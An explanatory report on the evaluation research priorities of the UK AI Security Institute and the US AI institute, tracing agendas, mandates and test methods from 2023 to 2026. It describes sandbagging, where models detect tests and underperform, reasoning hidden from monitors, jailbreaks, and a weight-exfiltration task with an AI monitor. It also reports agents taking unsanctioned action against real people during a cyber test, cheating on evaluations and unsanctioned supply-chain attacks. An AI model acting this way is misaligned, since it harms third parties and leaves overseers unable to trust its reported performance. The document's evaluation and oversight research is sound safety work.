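# Evaluation research priorities of government AI safety and security institutes

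## What are these institutes, and what is an evaluation research priority?

A government AI institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and works on better ways of testing them. Britain and the United States founded theirs in 2023, and Canada, Australia and several other countries have since created their own. The institutes look for abilities that could do serious damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and share their findings with their governments and the model's developer. They also publish some of their results, methods and software, and some list what they do not yet know how to measure.

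Most of the testing depends on voluntary agreements, under which a developer lets the institute evaluate a model before its release (a pre-deployment test) and the institute reports back. OpenAI and Anthropic signed such agreements with the American institute in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (2026). That order, of 2 June 2026, set up a framework in which developers may give the US government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. Tom's Hardware notes in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that the order creates no power to license or pre-clear a model. The British institute, AISI, also works by cooperation. Its *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) lists "independent technical partner to labs" among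 the institute's roles.

An institute that finds a dangerous ability can therefore warn the developer and its own government, but it mostly cannot stop the release. Governments have other powers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The institute's own list of duties does not include imposing such restrictions.

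### Names and dates

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. The American body has had three names. President Biden's executive order on AI created it in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the second name on 3 June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The third came after President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers the same technologies.

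| Short name | Full name | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | AI Safety Institute, then AI Security Institute | Since November 2023 |
| US AISI | US AI Safety Institute | 2023 to June 2025 |
| CAISI | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 to autumn 2026 |
| CAISSI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | Since autumn 2026 |
| International Network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes | Since November 2024 |

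### Kinds of evaluation

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. The quickest kind is the question set, in which testers give a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the answers. UK AISI published its early lessons on this method in September 2024.

Agent tasks take longer to build. An agent is an AI model with tools and permission to take many steps towards a goal, so the test needs an environment in which it can act, such as simulated websites, networks and files. In one task that UK AISI built, the agent has to copy a model's weights (its trained parameters) out of a system while completing a legitimate job, and a second language model monitors for signs of the theft. The task is one of 50 that test whether an AI system could replicate itself across the internet. Scoring such tests is also difficult. In Associated Press'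 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the example of booking a flight. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight, but a tester who does not read through the steps can miss a serious mistake made on the way to a correct booking.

Some evaluations depend on skilled people. In expert probing, specialists work with the model in open-ended sessions and try to get as much useful help from it as they can. UK AISI pairs cybersecurity experts with AI experts for this, and they estimate, among other things, the least human input an agent needs to finish a task. In red teaming, experts attack the system itself. UK AISI red-teamed early versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch dangerous exchanges with a model.

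Human uplift studies test people rather than models. They measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources. In its 2025 agenda, UK AISI planned a study that would give some people with little cyber skill access to AI models and others only the internet, then measure uplift as the difference in how well the groups did a range of cyber tasks.

A safeguard test measures how well a protective measure holds. In October 2026, UK AISI published one on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and alter. The safeguard was to filter the data used in the models' initial training. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, the further training a user can do after downloading a model. Testers often use red teaming to test safeguards, and many agent tasks also test them, so a single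 exercise can belong to several of these kinds.

### Can it, does it tend to, can it be made to?

Evaluations also differ in what they measure. A capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something. A propensity evaluation measures whether the model tends to do it without being asked. A test of safeguard strength measures whether a determined user can make the model do what its developer has tried to prevent.

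Tests of capability, propensity and safeguards need different evidence. One clear success is usually enough to establish a capability, but a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since better prompts or tools might have produced a success. Propensity is hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. If a model takes some harmful action once in a thousand runs, the chance that a tester sees no instance of it in 100 runs is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 per cent. UK AISI's agenda calls for new sampling techniques for such low-probability behaviours. Safeguards are hard to test because the result depends on how good the attacker is.

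A single score can mix these questions together. To study criminal misuse, UK AISI collected requests for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and some that also had innocent uses, and reworded them to make a larger set. A language model then graded each response as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. UK AISI interprets a high share of substantial answers as both a high propensity to comply and a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the score can't separate the two. It also doesn't show whether the advice would have worked, because the test measured only compliance, in single text exchanges. UK AISI lists these limits and says it plans to go beyond them.

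*AgentHarm*, a set of harmful agent tasks that UK AISI helped release in 2025, comes closer to covering all three. Leading models complied with many malicious requests without any attack. Simple jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with a request its safeguards should block, also worked on agents. The jailbroken agents kept their abilities and could carry out a harmful task over several coherent steps, whereas a jailbreak that left the model confused would be much less dangerous.

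### What makes something a research priority

An evaluation research priority is an unsolved problem in testing that an institute says it will work on. The documents that state these priorities also describe risk areas and routine tests, which are easy to mistake for priorities. A risk area is a kind of harm that an institute monitors. UK AISI's agenda names six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skill that can also serve harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. A routine test is a procedure that staff already know how to run and can repeat on each new model.

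Cyber misuse, for example, is a risk area. By May 2025, UK AISI had built more than 80 automated evaluations for it, with the hardest tasks requiring roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert. Running these evaluations on a new model is a routine test. The research problem arises because, as UK AISI reports, its fast automated tests often fail to show the most a model could do in the hands of a sophisticated attacker.

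A score records what a model did with one set of prompts, one set of tools and one computing budget. The model's ceiling is the best result across every combination an attacker might try. Testers try only some of these, so a score gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Expert probing gets closer to the ceiling, but it takes specialists' time, and pre-deployment tests have deadlines. In 2025, UK AISI said it aimed to improve its own cyber agents until they could reach the ceiling without expert probing. This kind of work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. By the summer of 2026, UK AISI was reporting that higher caps on an agent's computing budget changed its measured capability and the apparent rate of progress across the field.

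A priority can become a routine test once researchers have solved enough of it. UK AISI's 2025 agenda lists cyber ranges as something still to build. These are simulated company and industrial networks in which an agent must carry out a full sequence of attack steps. By March 2026 the institute had tested seven models on two of them. In the following weeks it included multi-step attack simulations in its reports on two newly announced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

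Priorities also differ from a mandate, which is what a government has told an institute to do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's official web page, lists the centre's duties, which include evaluating capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This mandate sets the risk areas but not how to measure them.

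*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI post by Keller, Steed and Bergman, discusses problems in how to evaluate AI. One is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A developer may claim that a model reasons mathematically when the benchmark shows only that it answered maths problems accurately. Other questions in the post include what human performance to compare a model with, how to state the uncertainty in a score, how well tests before release predict effects after it, and how to measure what a safeguard changes in the world.

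Institutes also differ in how firmly they commit to their priorities. UK AISI introduces its lists as samples of topics it plans to address. Keller and colleagues present questions that CAISI has identified as important, and invite comment on how the centre can best support work on them. These questions are priorities in a weaker sense, because CAISI may hope that others will answer some of them.

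### What the documents can show

An agenda or strategy paper is good evidence of what an institute intended when it published the paper. UK AISI calls its agenda a snapshot, and published it partly to find collaborators and encourage funding for the field, which gave it a reason to feature problems that outsiders can help with. Lists of open questions are better evidence of which problems staff think are unsolved. Draft guidelines, such as those US AISI issued in a second public draft, contain practices an institute is nearly ready to recommend, and comparing successive drafts can show where it changed its position.

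Test reports are the strongest evidence of work done. For example, the joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model that UK AISI and US AISI published in December 2024 shows that they tested the model before its release. Such reports rarely list the tests that staff wanted to run but could not. Grant calls and bounties show where an institute will pay for other people's work. In November 2024, UK AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps. A payment is more convincing evidence of a priority than a statement of interest, but it can only fund work on problems that outsiders can study without secret material.

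It helps to check stated priorities against later publications. UK AISI's 2025 agenda discusses at length sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on an evaluation. That plan led to a trial of ten methods for detecting it, which the institute published in December 2025. But some publications respond to events rather than to a prior plan. In 2026, after AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, UK AISI published posts on the security of its test environment and on why the model had behaved as it did.

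In all these documents, the institutes describe their own work, and they leave things out. UK AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives, and it omits the details of its dual-use science work from its agenda. The amount of space on cyber in the agenda is therefore no evidence that biology and chemistry matter less to the institute. Some of the dual-use work becomes public later by other routes, as the study of protein models did.

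The American record has larger gaps. The executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why the centre's reports on how safely AI systems performed had stopped appearing. NIST's news list for November does include a new CAISSI document, but it offers guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents during training and evaluation, not test results. CAISSI may well have continued testing models since the summer of 2026, and the lack of published reports is weak evidence either way.

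## How did the UK institute's evaluation priorities change from 2023 onwards?

UK AISI has changed its name since 2023, but its main subjects have stayed largely the same. Its founding paper of November 2023 and its research agenda of May 2025 both cover misuse, loss of control, effects on people and society, and the strength of safeguards. The larger changes were within those subjects. The institute dropped bias from its work on society and added crime, made its tests longer and more realistic, and from early 2025 put more effort into reducing risks as well as measuring them.

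### The founding paper, November 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the first plans for the institute in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper for Parliament. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government research team formed earlier that year. Its mission was to reduce the chance that sudden progress in AI would surprise Britain and the rest of the world. It would evaluate advanced systems, do its own safety research and pass information between governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate AI or decide whether a company could release a model, and its tests would not certify any system as safe.

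The paper named four areas for early evaluations. The first was dual-use capabilities, where testers would measure how much a system could help someone commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, acquire weapons, persuade people or run a large disinformation campaign. The second was societal impacts, which covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and trust in institutions. The institute expected to study some of these in systems already in public use. The third was safeguards, which the institute would attack to find their limits. The fourth was loss of control, including systems' abilities to deceive human operators, replicate themselves and adapt to attempts to intervene.

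These are mostly risk areas. A separate list of research projects covers the unsolved measurement problems, including how to measure AI's diffuse effects on society and how to close the "evaluation-capability gap", the tendency of evaluators to underestimate what a system can do. That gap is the reason for elicitation, and the institute discusses it again in later accounts of its methods.

The paper's treatment of bias and its definitions of safety and security matter for what came later. It included bias as a subject for evaluation and proposed tools to search training data for it. It also defined safety and security separately and put both in scope. AI safety meant understanding and preventing any kind of harm from AI, including social and economic harm. AI security meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks.

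### A narrower plan, February 2024

The AI Safety Institute (2024), which by then had about two dozen researchers, published its own plan three months later, in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. It chose risks that seemed both significant and plausible, in areas where it had the expertise or could find a partner who did. The plan narrowed misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber offence, and no longer listed disinformation campaigns. It moved persuasion to a heading called "autonomous systems", alongside deception and self-replication. That heading also included the ability to create more capable AI models, which the founding paper had mentioned only as something evaluations might track.

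The institute kept the societal impacts heading, with the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield in charge, but changed its description. It would now study how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for. The description no longer mentioned bias, although the same document reported a substantial piece of work on it.

In that study, staff wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests and personalities and had a language model, acting as each teenager's friend, recommend a career. They then varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. When a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13 per cent of the time and a historian 74 per cent of the time. Staff also repeated an earlier study of stereotypes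 in image models and found that the bias persisted in newer ones.

The institute planned to build on this with studies of real users, focused on psychological effects and how AI changes what people believe. The institute did test for bias in its first months, but its focus seems to have been moving away from this a year before ministers ruled it out.

Later priorities addressed weaknesses in some of the other early results. The security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into separate tasks and compared language models with experts on each. It concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of the tasks, but it relied on expert judgement and did not measure how people performed without a model. An uplift study includes that measurement for comparison.

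### Harder tests and a more formal process, May to October 2024

The AI Security Institute's May 2024 update, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, reported results for five unnamed, publicly available language models. Several answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. In cybersecurity, models solved simple challenges written for high-school students but struggled with those for university students. The two best agents completed between 20 and 40 per cent of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of the much longer ones. Basic jailbreaks worked on all the models the institute attacked.

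The update ends with plans that follow closely from these results. Since models could already match experts at recalling knowledge, the institute wanted to test whether they could plan and carry out longer scientific work, and it had begun uplift studies as randomised controlled trials. It was also building long cyber tasks in realistic settings. It planned a range of agent tests, from complete scenarios matching a specific risk to small parts of one. In its safeguard work, it wanted to know how likely a real user would be to find a given attack and whether the answers the attack produced were correct.

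The update had no section on societal impacts, only a remark that research on AI's direct effects on users was under way. It covered only a selection of the institute's work, so the missing section alone is weak evidence about the institute's priorities.

By October 2024 the institute had tested several models before their release, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is largely about how to do this well against a deadline. The institute kept the four areas from February. Societal impacts now included whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. The team responsible had also started to consider social destabilisation and criminal misuse, about four months before the renaming made crime prominent.

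Most of the changes concerned method. Staff had begun risk modelling, which involves mapping the steps from a model's ability to a real harm and then designing tests to match those steps. They had also started to identify capability thresholds, which are abilities that should trigger protective measures once a model has them. In the long term, they aimed to decide in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. Without such a rule, officials and developers can disagree about whether a worrying score calls for action.

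The institute was also piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one or two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they show a relevant increase in capability, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation, new attacks and some expert red teaming. Large increases lead to full red teaming and possibly human uplift studies, which can take several weeks. The scheme saves time only if the automated tests predict what the later tiers would find, because a false negative in the first tier can stop testing too early. The institute called this a key open question. It was also unsure whether to build narrow agent tasks or larger, more realistic ones, and whether it could do most of its testing on an earlier model similar to the one a developer was about to release.

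### The renaming, February 2025

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and cover subjects including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

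The release also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle and his department repeated the point several times that month in slightly different words. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not looking into free speech or deciding what counts as bias. His written statement to UK Parliament ten days later was softer, saying that their work "doesn't centre on" these subjects. The text on Parallel Parliament (2025) adds that his department dealt with them elsewhere, and mentions a programme called the fairness innovation challenge. On the same day, he wrote to a select committee chair that the institute would not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). None of these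 statements bans studies of bias outright, but they gave staff little reason to propose one.

Kyle presented the change as a shift in emphasis. He said the institute's work "won't change" and told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure, because the government had originally aimed to explore all the risks, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control.

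The earlier documents partly support each account. Bias was an evaluation priority in November 2023, and the institute published a test of it in February 2024, so Kyle's "always" is an overstatement. But bias was missing from the institute's lists of priorities throughout 2024, so the renaming mostly confirmed a change that had already happened. None of the earlier documents had a heading for free speech. Criminal misuse, previously a topic within the societal impacts team, got its own team, with the Home Office as a partner.

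The meaning of "security" also changed. In the founding paper, AI security meant protecting AI systems from attackers, while in the new name it mainly means protecting the country and its citizens from people who use AI to attack them. The institute changed its description of its work to fit. In November 2024, the AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* listed becoming the leading authority on the science of assessing model safety as the first of its three lines of work. The equivalent line in the 2025 agenda is becoming a technical expert in "AI security and safety".

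The press release did not mention loss of control, but the institute's next two statements of its plans gave work on it more prominence than before.

### More work on solutions, March 2025

The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, published on 11 March, argues that AI abilities are growing faster than the means of keeping them safe. The institute had spent the past year building evaluations. It would now expand its research on reducing the risks and pay for outside research through a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000.

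The post describes three teams. Safeguards Analysis deals with misuse by people. Its problems include open-weight models, attacks by third parties who tamper with the data a model trains on or reads, and the protection of models that companies host themselves. The Control team develops and tests ways to limit the damage from AI systems that might deliberately work against their operators. The Alignment team looks for ways to make systems act as people intend in the first place.

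This expanded earlier plans. The founding paper had already proposed research on safer systems, and the institute had announced work on alignment in February 2024. Tests were still needed, since a protective measure is of little use if nobody can tell whether it works. Alignment is especially hard to test because researchers usually check a model's behaviour by having people judge its answers, and people may be unable to judge the answers of a system more capable than they are. The post therefore calls for evaluations that do not depend on human labelling, including experiments that simulate imperfect human judgement.

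### The research agenda of May 2025

UK AISI's agenda, published on 6 May 2025, is much broader than any of the earlier documents. It divides the work into research on risks and research on solutions. The risk research covers six domains, and two teams, Science of Evaluations and Capabilities Post-Training, improve measurement across all of them. The teams from the March post make up the solutions side. When choosing subjects, the institute looked for severe and widespread harms or threats to national security, risks that the most advanced models make much worse, and solutions that a government research body is well placed to deliver.

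The table compares the agenda with the documents before it.

| Date | Document | Misuse | People and society | Autonomy and loss of control | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* | Cybercrime, biology and chemistry, weapons acquisition, persuasion, disinformation | Psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, discrimination, democracy | Deception, self-replication, adapting to human intervention | Limits of existing safeguards |
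| Feb 2024 | *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* | Chemistry and biology, cyber offence | Effects of interacting with AI, how people use it | Self-replication, persuasion and deception, creating more capable AI | Strength against varied threats |
| May 2024 | *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* | Longer scientific tasks, realistic cyber tasks | Direct effects on users | Wider range of agent tasks | Plausibility of attacks, more layers of protection |
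| Oct 2024 | *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* | Chemistry and biology, cyber offence | Manipulation, safety of AI advice, criminal misuse, social destabilisation | Agents whose actions might limit human oversight | Strength against varied threats |
| Feb 2025 | Press release on the renaming | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | No focus on bias or free speech | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
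| Mar 2025 | *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* | Covered under safeguards | Not a focus | Control, alignment | Hosted models, third-party attacks, open-weight models |
| May 2025 | Research agenda | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse | Societal resilience, human influence | Autonomous systems, control, alignment | Safeguard Analysis team |

**Cyber misuse.** The institute was concerned that attackers with AI could greatly increase the number and sophistication of cyberattacks. It already had a suite of over 80 automated tests, and its objectives were largely to make the results more meaningful. Besides building cyber ranges, staff planned to have people attempt the same tasks to check whether those they had rated as difficult were in fact difficult. They also wanted to study how agents fail. An agent that lacks the skill for a task and one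 that is blocked by a badly configured tool both score zero, but the second may succeed once somebody fixes the tool.

Part of the difficulty with criminal misuse was that the institute did not know which kinds of crime AI would increase most. It planned to compare the help models give on long tasks with what people can achieve by searching the internet. It also wanted to test audio, images and video, which scammers could use to impersonate someone, and to analyse real criminal prompts with developers and the police. These plans responded to limits the institute had acknowledged in its existing tests. The institute was separately exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material, a subject the February press release had covered.

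**Dual-use science.** The agenda lists this domain but gives no objectives for it.

**Autonomous systems.** The institute expected that models might become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and wanted to know whether their restrictions and alignment were adequate for their abilities. Its method, which borrows from safety engineering in nuclear power and aviation, is to break a broad danger down into smaller abilities and build a test for each. Its objectives included finding out whether models can reason in ways that people monitoring their written reasoning would miss, and measuring tendencies such as self-preservation and the subversion of controls.

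The agenda covers sandbagging in the most detail and divides it into three scenarios. A model might take a harmful action so rarely that a limited number of test runs would miss it. It might wait to act until it sees evidence that the date is later than any pre-deployment test. Or it might recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Running more tests would help detect the rare action, but would not help with a model that can tell a test from real use.

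**Societal resilience** was a new priority in 2025. The institute said it was unclear how critical sectors were using AI, how quickly adoption would grow and how well British society would cope. It planned to collect evidence on adoption and to model large-scale risks such as overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many agents interact, and disruption to jobs. It did not list bias or discrimination among these risks. It would then work with others on ways to reduce the risks. The methods are interviews, case studies, field observation and usage data, so this work is closer to monitoring a society than to testing a model.

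The institute's research on human influence continued much of the older work on psychological effects. AI systems might learn to manipulate people, or steer them so subtly that they don't notice. The institute planned to study how persuasive systems are when they use more than text, how long interactions with AI that seeks a relationship affect people, and whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better off. One of its experiments was a game in which a detective tries to work out another player's gender by chatting with that player, who has been told either to be honest or to lie. A chatbot could take either role, so the game measured both how well it deceived people and how well it caught them lying.

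### The teams that work across all the risks

In the agenda, the Science of Evaluations team starts from the view that the field has no agreed methods or vocabulary, its tools are immature and its data analysis is haphazard. Part of the team's job is to challenge the institute's own claims. Its objectives included statistical software for tests with little data and tools for checking the quality of a result beyond its success rate. The team also aimed to predict what a new model could do before testing it, using facts about the model and results from earlier ones. It paid particular attention to how performance changes with computing budget. Good predictions would help staff decide what to focus on when testing time is short.

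The institute's elicitation team, Capabilities Post-Training, is concerned that officials who see only a model's weaker performance may underestimate what AI can do and how soon many people will have access to those capabilities. The team planned to study multi-agent systems and to do more work on open-weight models, because testers can alter them freely and they generally have weaker safeguards. It also aimed to estimate the money and expertise an attacker would need to get the same results, since the risk from a capability depends partly on how much time and skill it takes to elicit.

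On the solutions side, the Safeguard Analysis team worked on the risk of attackers misusing or disrupting AI systems. It wanted to test safeguards on agents in realistic environments and measure how much each safeguard costs and how much it inconveniences legitimate users, for example by blocking harmless requests. The team also planned to study how background, training and collaboration affect human jailbreakers' success, and to find out whether any effective protection exists for open-weight models.

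The Alignment team started from the view that no known method reliably prevents a sufficiently capable AI from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. Its work was largely theoretical, with an initial focus on honesty, and included sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The team also planned to build datasets for testing its theoretical claims on real models and to find out, for example, whether having AI systems debate each other improves performance.

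In October 2024, the institute hoped to tie each capability threshold to a set of evaluations and to specify in advance which results would count as crossing it. The later agenda keeps a looser version of this goal, frameworks that relate test results to real-world risks, but does not list the thresholds among its objectives. The institute may have continued the work privately, since detailed risk models contain sensitive information.

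### From agenda to publications, 2025 and 2026

AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no later research agenda, so readers have to infer its current priorities from its other publications.

The broadest of these is the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute published in December 2025 and which brings together two years of test results. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that it would become a regular publication. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time the institute's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, grew from minutes to several hours between model generations, although every system they tested remained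 vulnerable. The report also filled part of the agenda's gap on dual-use science, with results showing that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts to succeed at laboratory work.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the report as shared evidence for policy decisions and for work with developers. The report makes no policy recommendations and sets no research objectives, but it shows which tests were becoming too easy to measure further progress and which were still hard. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, models still struggled with realistic cyber challenges that required them to succeed at several stages. By the spring of 2026, however, AISI had seen two models complete one of its multi-step attack simulations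 from beginning to end.

Cyber became the most visible part of the institute's work in 2026, with at least eight posts on what models could do in attack or defence. Two of them compared open-weight models with closed ones. By the summer, leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison helps answer the agenda's question of how soon dangerous capabilities become widely available.

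The red-team posts show growing interest in propensity. The 2025 agenda described propensity tests mostly as something to develop. During 2026 the institute published evaluations of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, studied which features of a model's environment lead it to act against its user's intentions, and found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target through software the target relies on. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activity of this kind more often than the company's earlier models. By then, an incident during one of the institute's own cyber tests had already made this a practical problem.

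The tone has changed considerably since the Trends Report. In December 2025, Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that early signs of autonomy appeared only in tightly controlled experiments, and that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

Transparency also seems to have become a larger part of the institute's work. In the agenda, studying AI reasoning that people cannot read was one objective within autonomous systems. In May 2026, the institute published a report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, under a new blog category called Model Transparency. The new category suggests growth in the subject, but it is weak evidence of how the institute divides its staff.

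Work in the other domains continued with less publicity. The institute published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* in December 2025, and later a test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when asked, in five languages and in text and speech. For societal resilience, it analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what people use agents for, and ran a pilot study of productivity at work. Its framework for fraud and cybercrime covers three complex scenarios but is limited to text-based models, so it does not yet include the tests of audio, images and video promised in the agenda. A partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs, announced in February 2026, may help with the audio tests.

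Some objectives have no visible result. For example, the list of posts includes no findings from the planned comparison of cyber novices with and without AI. The institute may have dropped or delayed the study, or kept the results within government.

The AI Security Institute has also begun to offer its methods to others. In June 2026 it released an engineering playbook, with some of its own software, for organisations that want to build an evaluation platform. On 12 October it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. This post is about what companies should do, whereas the 2025 agenda was mainly a plan for the institute's own research. It is the closest thing to a new statement of priorities since that agenda, but does not replace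 it.

On the same day, AI minister Kanishka Narayan gave the institute the additional task of working with the NCSC and a government department on ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan also announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute had said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, but ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said he was confident that testing could continue,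 but added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

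## What did the US AI Safety Institute plan to measure under its first mandate?

US AISI started in November 2023, the same month as its British counterpart. It took on a list of tasks, some with deadlines, from an executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October, whereas British ministers described their institute's purpose in a policy paper. The order's evaluation tasks concentrated on AI that could help people build weapons or attack computer networks, so the security focus of later years was largely present from the start.

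### The executive order and the choice of NIST

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, 270 days to write guidelines for red teaming, help provide test environments, and start work on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating capabilities that could cause harm, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The institute's job was to support those mandates, according to Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024).

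Much of this concerned "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
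- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control or oversight through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still be able to help with them, so testers have to find out what it can do once somebody has removed or bypassed the refusals.

The order also directed the Commerce Secretary to make developers of these models report the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software tools to influence events. The interim rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. NIST's guidelines were voluntary,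 but they would have affected which test results companies had to report to the government.

NIST develops standards and measurement methods, usually ones that other people can repeat. The order gave it no power to approve or block a model. Much of the institute's guidelines and test reports covers questions that matter to a measurement agency, such as whether another laboratory would get the same score, how large the error is, and what the score implies about harm outside the test.

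Some of the work went to other bodies. The Department of Energy had to build its own tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. In May 2024, NIST launched ARIA, a separate programme for "sociotechnical" testing, which considers AI systems together with the people and settings they affect.

### The strategic vision, May 2024

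The institute's first general plan started from two principles, which NIST summarised as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, develop and spread safety practices, and support cooperation between the organisations working on them. The institute thought the field lacked standard metrics for the most advanced models and had underdeveloped testing methods. It planned to test advanced models itself, write evaluation guidelines and coordinate technical research.

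These aims are broad enough to fit almost any AI safety institute. The guidelines that followed two months later are much more informative about what US AISI thought developers should measure.

### Guidelines on misuse, July 2024

US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which NIST numbers AI 800-1, deals with people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. NIST published the first draft on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days allowed. The draft covers weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who have not consented. It leaves bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's false statements) to other government guidance. It also does little to address the order's third example, a model evading human control, because a model that does this on its own initiative is not being misused. UK AISI, by contrast, already had a heading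 for autonomous systems.

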